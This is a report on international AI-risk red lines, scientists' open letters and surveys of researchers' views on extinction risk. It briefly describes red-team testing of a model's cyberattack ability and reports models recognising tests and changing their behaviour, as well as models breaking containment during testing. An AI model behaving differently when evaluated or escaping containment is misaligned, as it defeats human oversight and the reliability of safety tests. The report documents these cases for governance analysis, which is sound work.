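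Testers cannot let a model attack a real bank, so they would build a copy of a company's network. They would remove the model's safeguards, because the red line concerns ability, then give it ordinary hacking tools and a goal, such as locking the payment system, and let it work without help. If the model succeeded, they would use similar attacks on real companies to estimate the damage.

A success would be fairly convincing, but a failure would not. Suppose the model succeeds in one attempt out of 100, and the testers run 20 attempts. The chance that all 20 fail and the model passes is 82%. A criminal who then ran it 1,000 times could expect about ten successes. The testers would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

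More attempts would not solve every problem. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model may fail a test and then succeed in a slightly different setting, or after it is given extra training or tools. They conclude that any decision based on a model staying behind a red line needs a large safety margin. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently. The 2026 Singapore contributors cite an evaluation of Claude 4.6 in which the testing organisation Apollo Research noticed this so often that it could not treat its results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

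Some researchers have tried to make red lines measurable. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework with early-warning indicators and red lines for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. They then evaluated 18 leading models against it.

Current models have very probably crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks. By April 2026 the London signatories were writing that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. In September OpenAI put Astra in its "Critical" category, and a model that can attack many well-defended systems on its own could presumably cause serious financial losses. The Beijing line prohibits the ability to carry out such attacks, whereas the Shanghai version prohibits carrying them out, so a model can cross the Beijing line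 even if nobody has documented a fully autonomous attack with losses on that scale.

In London, the scientists asked for testing, delays that need not be permanent, and early access for defenders, but did not call for such models to be withdrawn. This is a retreat from the Beijing position, under which the models should not exist. There is a good reason for it, since a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who have to fix it. But the retreat suggests that the Beijing group drew its line without deciding what to do about a dangerous ability that is also useful. More than two years later, the Singapore contributors still listed "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control as a research priority.

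### Influence on governments

ITU, a UN agency, makes the clearest claim of influence in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which says such meetings "informed" later official negotiations. The supporting footnote cites a paper whose first author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. The paper is therefore not independent confirmation, though the claim may still be true.

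The best circumstantial evidence that the Beijing red lines influenced ministers is the Seoul ministers' statement, which appeared ten weeks later and covers three of the same dangers: deception, self-copying and weapons. But company policies and the British draft for Bletchley had already included some of these ideas, so the overlap could also come from a common source.

The organisers have reached senior people. They report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the Beijing red lines, though this may have been politeness. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. He separately met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI notes that the official accounts of these meetings do not specify which risks Hinton and the officials discussed.

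The statements may also have influence through their signatories' other jobs. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, runs Singapore's AI safety institute. They can bring ideas from a private meeting into official work without anyone citing a statement, so this kind of influence is plausible but almost impossible to measure.

Governments have not adopted the main demands. No summit declaration contains a list of red lines, and developers can sell AI abroad without passing an international audit. In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries called for mandatory testing before release, as the London group had done in April, but that summer's incidents are a more obvious cause of the leaders' call than the group's statement. Red lines have gained more support outside government, and an open letter with many more signatories called for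 them in September 2025.

### Whom the signatories represent

The organisers choose whom to invite, and people who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to spend several days drafting a warning about it. The lists of signatories also overlap, with seven people signing all four statements from Oxford to Shanghai. Two of the seven, Heide and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, lead organisations that helped arrange the meetings. Four of the 32 signatories in Venice worked for the Safe AI Forum. Six of the eight members of the first Singapore planning committee had also signed an IDAIS statement.

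The Venice list includes Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, so Gardels's phrase "disinterested scientists" doesn't quite fit the signatories. None of the four lists includes Arvind Narayanan, the sceptic who advised the International AI Safety Report, and none names an employer in Africa, Latin America or India. New America's *To achieve global AI cooperation we need multidisciplinary dialogues* argues for bringing in more civil society groups and people from the Global South.

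Because of this objection, the statements cannot be used to show what most AI researchers think. The objection matters less for the organisers' own purpose, which is to find out whether well-informed people from rival countries can agree on specific wording. Thirty carefully chosen people are enough for that, although their agreement would be more impressive if the group included a few serious sceptics.

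The second objection is that the Chinese signatories do not formally speak for Beijing. Some of them are close to the state, however. Fu Ying, who signed three of the statements, is a former vice foreign minister. Two of the Shanghai signatories work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated body that advises on policy and helps set standards. The government also let the group meet twice in China and present its conclusions to officials. People in these positions would be unlikely to sign something their government strongly opposed, so their signatures are reasonable evidence that Beijing tolerates the ideas.

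Chinese leaders have made similar statements about human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a call for mankind to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Premier Li Qiang told a Shanghai conference in July 2025 that people should always control AI. At the same event, Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo that April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. He is not on any of the four lists, which suggests that people outside these meetings share the concern.

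But tolerating a statement is much easier than accepting its demands. China did not join the Seoul ministers' statement, for example. The American signatories' views are no better a guide to their government's position. Russell and Dawn Song, both of Berkeley, signed statements calling for international institutions to govern AI, an idea the White House rejects.

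## Open letters with many signatures

Thousands of people can sign an open letter, but a small group writes the text and everyone else can only accept or decline it. The scientists who met in Oxford and Beijing, by contrast, negotiated their wording before they signed it.

### How organisers collect signatures

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. They consulted experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign.

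Organisers usually approach well-known people before publication, since the names attract much of the press coverage. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence came out on 22 October 2025 with more than 700 names, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Members of the public could then add their names, and the institute counted more than 15,000 signatures by that evening. The Center for AI Safety later reported a total of over 50,000 in a newsletter.

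The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but the web page of the institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) gives the statement's total as 134,015. The institute probably updated the two counters at different times. Both totals mostly measure how far the campaign spread, and the first 700 names are better evidence of what informed people think.

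Other organisers restrict who can sign. The French AI safety group CeSIA and The Future Society manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which accepts only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement". Staff review each submission. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by employees of frontier AI companies.

### Six letters, 2023 to 2026

The launch figure for the extinction statement comes from Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The figures for the October 2026 letter come from Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The last column lists what happened afterwards, whether or not the letter caused it.

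| Letter | Demand | Signatories | Countries | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810, from professors to the general public | No total given | No company paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | More than 350 at launch: scientists, company heads and public figures | Include the US, Canada, the UK, China, Taiwan and Russia | Governments at Bletchley recognised "catastrophic" harm but did not mention extinction |
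| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | More than 300 people and 90 organisations | Include Colombia, Ireland, Italy, China, Nigeria and Bangladesh | No agreement by early December 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists agree that development is safe and the public supports it | More than 700 at launch, then tens of thousands | No total given | No prohibition |
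| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for international tools to control the speed of automated AI research | 1,386 employees of AI companies | No total given; best-known names work mostly for American companies | The US and China endorsed a dialogue on AI in September |
| Researchers' letter, October 2026 | An international body to set containment standards and record security incidents | About 400 scientists | 34 | No such body, though the Paris Call covered incident reporting |

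### The shorter the text, the easier to sign

The pause letter runs to several hundred words and calls for new regulators, audits, watermarks on AI-generated content and liability for harm, as well as the pause itself. More than 1,800 chief executives had signed within days, according to the Future of Life Institute. But *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) points out that the signatories did not include executives from the major AI developers, who could have carried out the pause. Two months later, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which did not call on them to stop any of their work.

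A specific demand also lets outsiders check whether it was met. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) found that a year after the letter, the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. The extinction statement can't be checked as clearly because it doesn't specify what treating a risk as a global priority would involve. Aguirre also lists government action that followed the pause letter, including the Bletchley summit and the EU's AI Act. The letter may have helped, but it cannot have been the origin of the AI Act, which the institute was already supporting when it published the letter.

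Length is only a rough guide to how much a text demands. The Statement on Superintelligence has 30 words, eight more than the extinction statement, yet it calls for a "prohibition". The more a text leaves open, the easier it is to sign, and even this one leaves a great deal open. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell describing the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, saying that experts "want to ban it".

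The prohibition ends when there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", but the statement does not define either condition. The prohibition would work like a demanding safety rule if the agreement of 60% of researchers and a simple majority of the public were enough, but it might never end if nearly everyone had to agree.

The red lines campaign does not ask signatories to endorse any particular red line. This helps explain why its supporters include both Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, also signed as an organisation, although its safety framework is overdue.

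The campaign set a deadline and suggested how governments could meet it. Governments could endorse a first set of red lines in New Delhi in February 2026 and refine them at the UN dialogue in July. They could then start treaty negotiations by the end of the year through a General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement. The New Delhi Declaration contains no red lines, and the UN dialogue had no mandate to write rules. National leaders came closest to the campaign's proposal in September 2026, when they called for mandatory testing, but they asked states only to "explore" an institution.

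The organisers have held six workshops and report that the same six dangers came up at each, including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and harm to children. They describe the workshops' lists as independent, but the same organisers ran all six and presumably chose many of the guests. They also name US vice-president JD Vance among leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, a claim that is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris.

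### What "global priority" commits a signatory to

According to the one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" threats like pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who signs it accepts that the risk is real and that people can reduce it.

The wording commits the signatories to little else. "A" priority leaves room for others, and "alongside" puts AI in the same group as pandemics and nuclear war without ranking the three. The sentence gives no probability, date or cause, and it doesn't specify who should act, what they should do or what they should give up to do it.

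People with very different views on AI risk can sign the same one-sentence statement. Even a very low estimate of the risk is enough reason to sign. If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, the expected number of deaths in a world of eight billion people is eight million, roughly the official death toll from Covid-19. A professor with that estimate might want more research funding. Another signatory might put the risk at 30% and want to close the leading laboratories, while the head of one of those laboratories might think the safest course is to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

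The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, went further than the statement itself. It headed its press release with the claim that the risk was "on Scale with Nuclear War", and its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for "the same level of effort" as the world had made on nuclear weapons. Signatories did not endorse either position by signing the statement.

The organisers kept the statement short to avoid disagreement among the signatories, according to techyes' *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*. The statement is explained in a preamble more than twice as long, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted. The preamble presents the one-sentence statement as a way to make severe risks easier to talk about.

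David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

Suppose 200 professors are each willing to speak publicly about extinction if at least 50 others do so at the same time. Nobody wants to go first, so all 200 stay silent, and each may wrongly conclude that few colleagues share the worry. An organiser can solve this by collecting their signatures in private and publishing them together. This is much easier with a text that needs no negotiation, since any change one professor asked for would need the other 199 to approve it.

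The first letter of this kind is the most informative because it reveals views that its signatories had kept to themselves. Once the subject is no longer taboo, a second letter signed by mostly the same people reveals much less.

### Why people signed

People often sign without agreeing with the whole text. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who signed the extinction statement, later wrote on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than on the word "extinction". The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that some signatories of the pause letter had reservations and said that full agreement on such difficult issues was not possible.

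Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* could give their reasons on its website, and 100 left comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the plan would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

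The statement asks for the ability to slow down, so people who want to use that ability now and people who hope never to need it can both support it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Gao's comment shows that at least one of them wanted to go slower. The comments help show the range of reasons, but only about 7% of the signatories wrote one, and people with strong views may have been more likely to comment.

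### Do the letters distract from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 letters argued that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already causes. The Future of Life Institute replied that it was also deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and damage to the environment, and that it had supported laws to address them. Hendrycks wanted governments to deal with both immediate and future risks.

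These replies show that the organisers care about both kinds of harm, but the critics' point was about officials' limited attention. The objection applies best to the extinction statement, which mentions no present harm. The pause letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs, and cites research on the social harms of language models, including a 2021 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. Weidinger, now at Google, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. The red lines campaign's examples include bans on mass surveillance and on AI systems that manipulate children.

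By the New Delhi summit, governments had dropped both catastrophic risks and present harms from their declarations. The summits therefore offer little support for the idea that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from present harms.

### Company self-interest

The heads of AI companies may benefit from warning that their products are extraordinarily powerful. Brian Merchant, a Los Angeles Times columnist, argued in 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing strategy. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the Center for AI Safety's campaign might be connected to executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had also asked for regulation and then gained a say in how legislators wrote the rules. Kantrowitz also called the center's funding opaque, and the center did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about it.

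People could also call for a pause for commercial reasons. Elon Musk signed the pause letter and was then reported to be backing a competitor to ChatGPT. A pause at the leading companies would have given any new rival time to catch up, although the Future of Life Institute thought six months was too short for that.

One reply to the claim that these warnings are marketing is that some come from people who no longer have a commercial reason to promote AI. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives toned it down in public. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how employees at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then added their own warnings. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and later signed the extinction statement.

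Self-interest helps to explain which letters executives sign. In 2023 the leaders of the main companies signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of them, but not the letter that would have stopped their work. *Pacing the Frontier* is somewhat harder to dismiss as self-interested, because the tools it requests could eventually slow the signatories' own companies. Amodei signed it, as did senior researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division, also signed it, although Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement.

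The signatories still asked the government to act and did not promise to slow down themselves, explaining that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. The Future of Life Institute had suggested the same in 2023, when it wrote that companies might privately welcome a pause. This explanation could be right, but a company that wants to keep going can also use competition as an excuse.

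### Experts and forecasts

A famous name can lead readers to accept a claim because of who makes it. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, attacked this kind of authority in September 2026 when he said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton estimates a 10–20% chance that AI will kill everyone within a few decades, which Huang called "not grounded on science". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus after being told it had a 10% chance of crashing.

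The comparison shows that a 10% risk can justify caution, but it doesn't answer Huang's objection. A mechanic's estimate for a bus can draw on records of thousands of similar buses, but there is no such record for human extinction. Huang has a large commercial interest in the opposite conclusion, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models. In the same interview, he said that laboratories without control of their AI should not release it, so he agreed with Hinton on at least one practical point.

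An AI researcher's signature is good evidence about what models can do and how poorly their developers understand them, but weaker evidence for a forecast that also depends on how governments, companies and armies behave. The actors and religious leaders who signed the Statement on Superintelligence have no special knowledge of whether the technology can be made safe. Their signatures are relevant to the statement's other condition, public consent, but the institute's own poll is better evidence of that. It found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

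Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October 2026 letter and has argued that recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The letter asks for new models to be kept off external networks at first, under independent oversight, and for incidents to be recorded in a register that would eventually be public. These are ordinary remedies for engineering failures, so LeCun's view conflicts less with the letter than it may seem to, and a sceptic about extinction could support every demand. David Lie of the University of Toronto said he and his colleagues drafted the letter because models were breaking containment during tests (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

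### False, repeated and missing names

Somebody shared the pause letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters or opponents added the names of people who had never agreed to sign. The institute improved its checks, but it vouched only for the names at the top of the list. Later organisers were more careful. The Center for AI Safety verified its signatories, and the red lines campaign sends a confirmation email as well as reviewing submissions. Fake entries matter most when someone cites the total as evidence, and less for the best-known signatories, who can object publicly if their names appear without permission.

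Repeated names are a bigger problem for anyone who treats the six letters as separate evidence. Hinton and Bengio each signed at least four of them. Dawn Song and OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba each signed the extinction statement, the red lines call and *Pacing the Frontier*. Adding the six totals would count these people several times and mix professors with members of the public who signed an online petition.

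Signatories of the early letters came mostly from North America and Britain, though the extinction statement had at least four at Chinese institutions, including Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng. Albert Efimov of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence also signed it. The red lines organisers did more to recruit from other regions, and their supporters include two AI institutes in Beijing and groups from Bangladesh, Nepal, India, Nigeria and Gambia. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* also lists former leaders or ministers from Colombia and Argentina.

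The October 2026 letter has signatories in 34 countries, but nearly 70 of the roughly 400, about one in six, are Canadian. That is a large share for a country with about half a percent of the world's population, and it probably reflects the contacts of the Canadians involved. A few signatures from each of many countries show that the concern is not confined to the West, but not how common it is among researchers in any one country, including Canada.

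## What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys can show how common worry about extreme risk is among AI researchers only if they include researchers who have not signed a statement about it.

### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, invited everyone it could find who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022 to take a survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18,459 invitations reached a working address and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The organisers offered each person $50 and did not mention risk in the invitation.

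Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table combines figures from the preprint and the peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025).

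| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

In the last row, the median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind. The same was true in 2022. Extinction from losing control cannot be the more likely of the two, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Describing a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely.

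Wording had a larger effect on dates. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. In a separate study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but their answers are not precise enough to distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% risk.

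### Why the median is 5% and the mean is 16%

Suppose ten researchers put the chance of extinction at 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median, the midpoint of the ordered list, is 5%. The mean is the total, 164, divided by ten, or 16.4%. The two highest estimates account for 120 of those 164 points. If the person at 80% switched to 10%, the mean would fall to 9.4% and the median would stay at 5%.

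These numbers are invented, but they resemble the real answers to the question about AI advances. In both, the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points.

Neither average means that the ten people agreed. Only two of them chose 5%, and nobody chose 16%. The median would also be 5% if all ten had given that answer, so the headline "experts put the risk at 5%" is misleading without the spread of answers.

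Officials who think each researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a researcher who answered 80% might be the one who is right. If they suspect that the highest answers come from careless or unusual respondents, they have reason to prefer the median.

### The researchers who did not reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He argued that they promoted the idea of AI as an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics also declined, the results overstate researchers' concern. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but they make up fewer than one in ten of the researchers invited, and the views of the 85% who did not respond are unknown.

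AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's method. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit because the survey mentioned extinction. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as the whole group. Researchers who had studied in Asia replied less often than others but gave higher estimates, which would bias the result downwards.

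This is good evidence that activists did not produce the 5% figure, but weaker evidence about people like Dietterich, who left the survey before answering any questions, although AI Impacts knows of only a few such cases.

A less careful method can produce a much higher estimate. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a nearly identical question, and the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are not a representative sample of any wider group.

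### Newer surveys and forecasting panels

The largest survey since then seems to contradict AI Impacts' findings. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

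The two results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. The AI Impacts respondents ranked false information first among 11 scenarios, and 86% called it a substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", but asking people for their single greatest worry cannot establish that. They also counted another 4% of answers separately, under alignment and control.

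The survey's reported response rate of 7.6% is the share of invited people who started it, but the analysed responses come from only about 4% of those invited.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. The 272 experts who took part in late 2025 judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths (about one person in 8,000 worldwide) or $100 billion in losses. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy counted too.

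The Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher threshold in May and June 2026, when it asked its standing panel of experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows the median answers, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
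| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Two people who share every view in this table would still differ fivefold in their estimates of the risk this century if one expected slow progress and the other expected rapid progress.

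The two panels are hard to reconcile on smaller disasters. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event did happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031, which implies roughly a 15% chance overall by that year. If the Delphi panel's 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks surely overlap, since one cyberattack could count under several headings, and the Delphi definition covers more kinds of harm. But the gap is still wide enough that a minister should ask which panel an adviser is quoting.

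### Have views moved?

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about extremely bad outcomes in the same way since 2016, and their median estimate of the probability was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, even though researchers in the later survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 instead of 2060.

The organisers ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results as of their October 2025 FAQ. The newer studies used different questions and respondents, so comparing them with the earlier surveys cannot show whether researchers have become more or less worried since 2023.

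For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at frontier companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, which may make them better informed, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress. Because the sample was small and hand-picked, the interviews are more useful for identifying arguments than for estimating how common each view is.

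### Why researchers disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, about 10% of those he emailed. He found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that people can switch off and thought others overstated catastrophic risk. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

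Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

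Causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The link is also weak in places. For example, familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risk, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, and found no clear effect on their views. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the warnings should have had some effect, though a few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind.

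His respondents were less divided than the two clusters imply. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could consistently find it concerning and think that colleagues who put it at 30% overstate it.

### China, the United States and Europe

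None of these surveys reliably compares Chinese, American and European researchers. The closest is the AI Impacts breakdown by where respondents took their first degree. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment was 10% among those who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. But "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea as well as China, and many of these people now work elsewhere.

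On the question with five outcomes, the Asian group's median probability for an "extremely good" result was 15%, against 10% for the North American group. Both groups' median for an "extremely bad" result was 5%, so the Asian group was not consistently more pessimistic.

Only 8% of the researchers who named a country in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worked in China, and the survey was in English. In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. According to the version of *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the students ranked existential risk third among their concerns, after surveillance and misinformation. Not all of these students will work on AI.

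*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compared public statements by experts in both countries and found that the experts seem to understand some concrete safety problems in the same way. This supports the statements signed by the scientists who met in Beijing and Venice, but both sources cover only people who chose to speak publicly.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

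Surveys show a range of opinion that signed statements hide, but the respondents are not necessarily good forecasters. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, less than three years after the survey.

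That miss was about what AI can do, which is the researchers' own subject. Forecasts of extinction are harder to check, because a forecast of 5% could have been right even if humanity survives.

Skilled forecasters gave lower estimates in a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues describe. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term questions, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. No one knows whether a good short-term record helps with such a question. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's organisers hope to learn more when its questions about 2030 can be scored. Those results will show only whether people who are good at medium-term forecasts hold different views about extinction.

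### Do experts agree that AI poses an extinction risk?

Surveys show that AI researchers disagree about extreme AI risk. About 42% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 64% of respondents disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

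Most of the AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 put at least a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad. AI Impacts acknowledges that it cannot tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Most respondents also agree that there is a risk of one of these outcomes, if any chance above zero counts as a risk.

Researchers agree more about precautions than about the danger. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. They were divided on slowing down, with 35% saying slower progress would be best for humanity and 38% preferring faster progress. Their views therefore fit the extinction statement, which called for making the risk a priority, much better than the pause letter.

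## How AI risk statements compare with climate science

Several proposals for governing AI take climate science as their model. Climate scientists agree far more closely about the cause of global warming than AI researchers do about the risk of extinction, and governments formally endorse the summaries of climate reports. Reaching that level of agreement and endorsement took scientists and governments decades.

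### From the Charney report to a treaty

In July 1979 nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, after the White House science office asked for an independent check on predictions of global warming. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. They looked for any physical effect that could cancel the warming and did not find one. They thought the oceans might delay the warming by decades, so people might get no clear warning until a large change was inevitable. They did not try to predict how much fuel people would burn, because they did not consider themselves competent to forecast human society.

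Researchers from several disciplines met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and again in 1985. According to the International Science Council, they concluded at the second meeting that the combined effect of all greenhouse gases could equal that of doubled CO2 before the middle of the 21st century, much sooner than many had assumed. They also asked policymakers to start working with them. Governments began to listen for reasons beyond the science. Franz points out in *The Development of an International Agenda* that the Villach conclusions coincided with extreme weather in the United States and an international agreement on the ozone layer.

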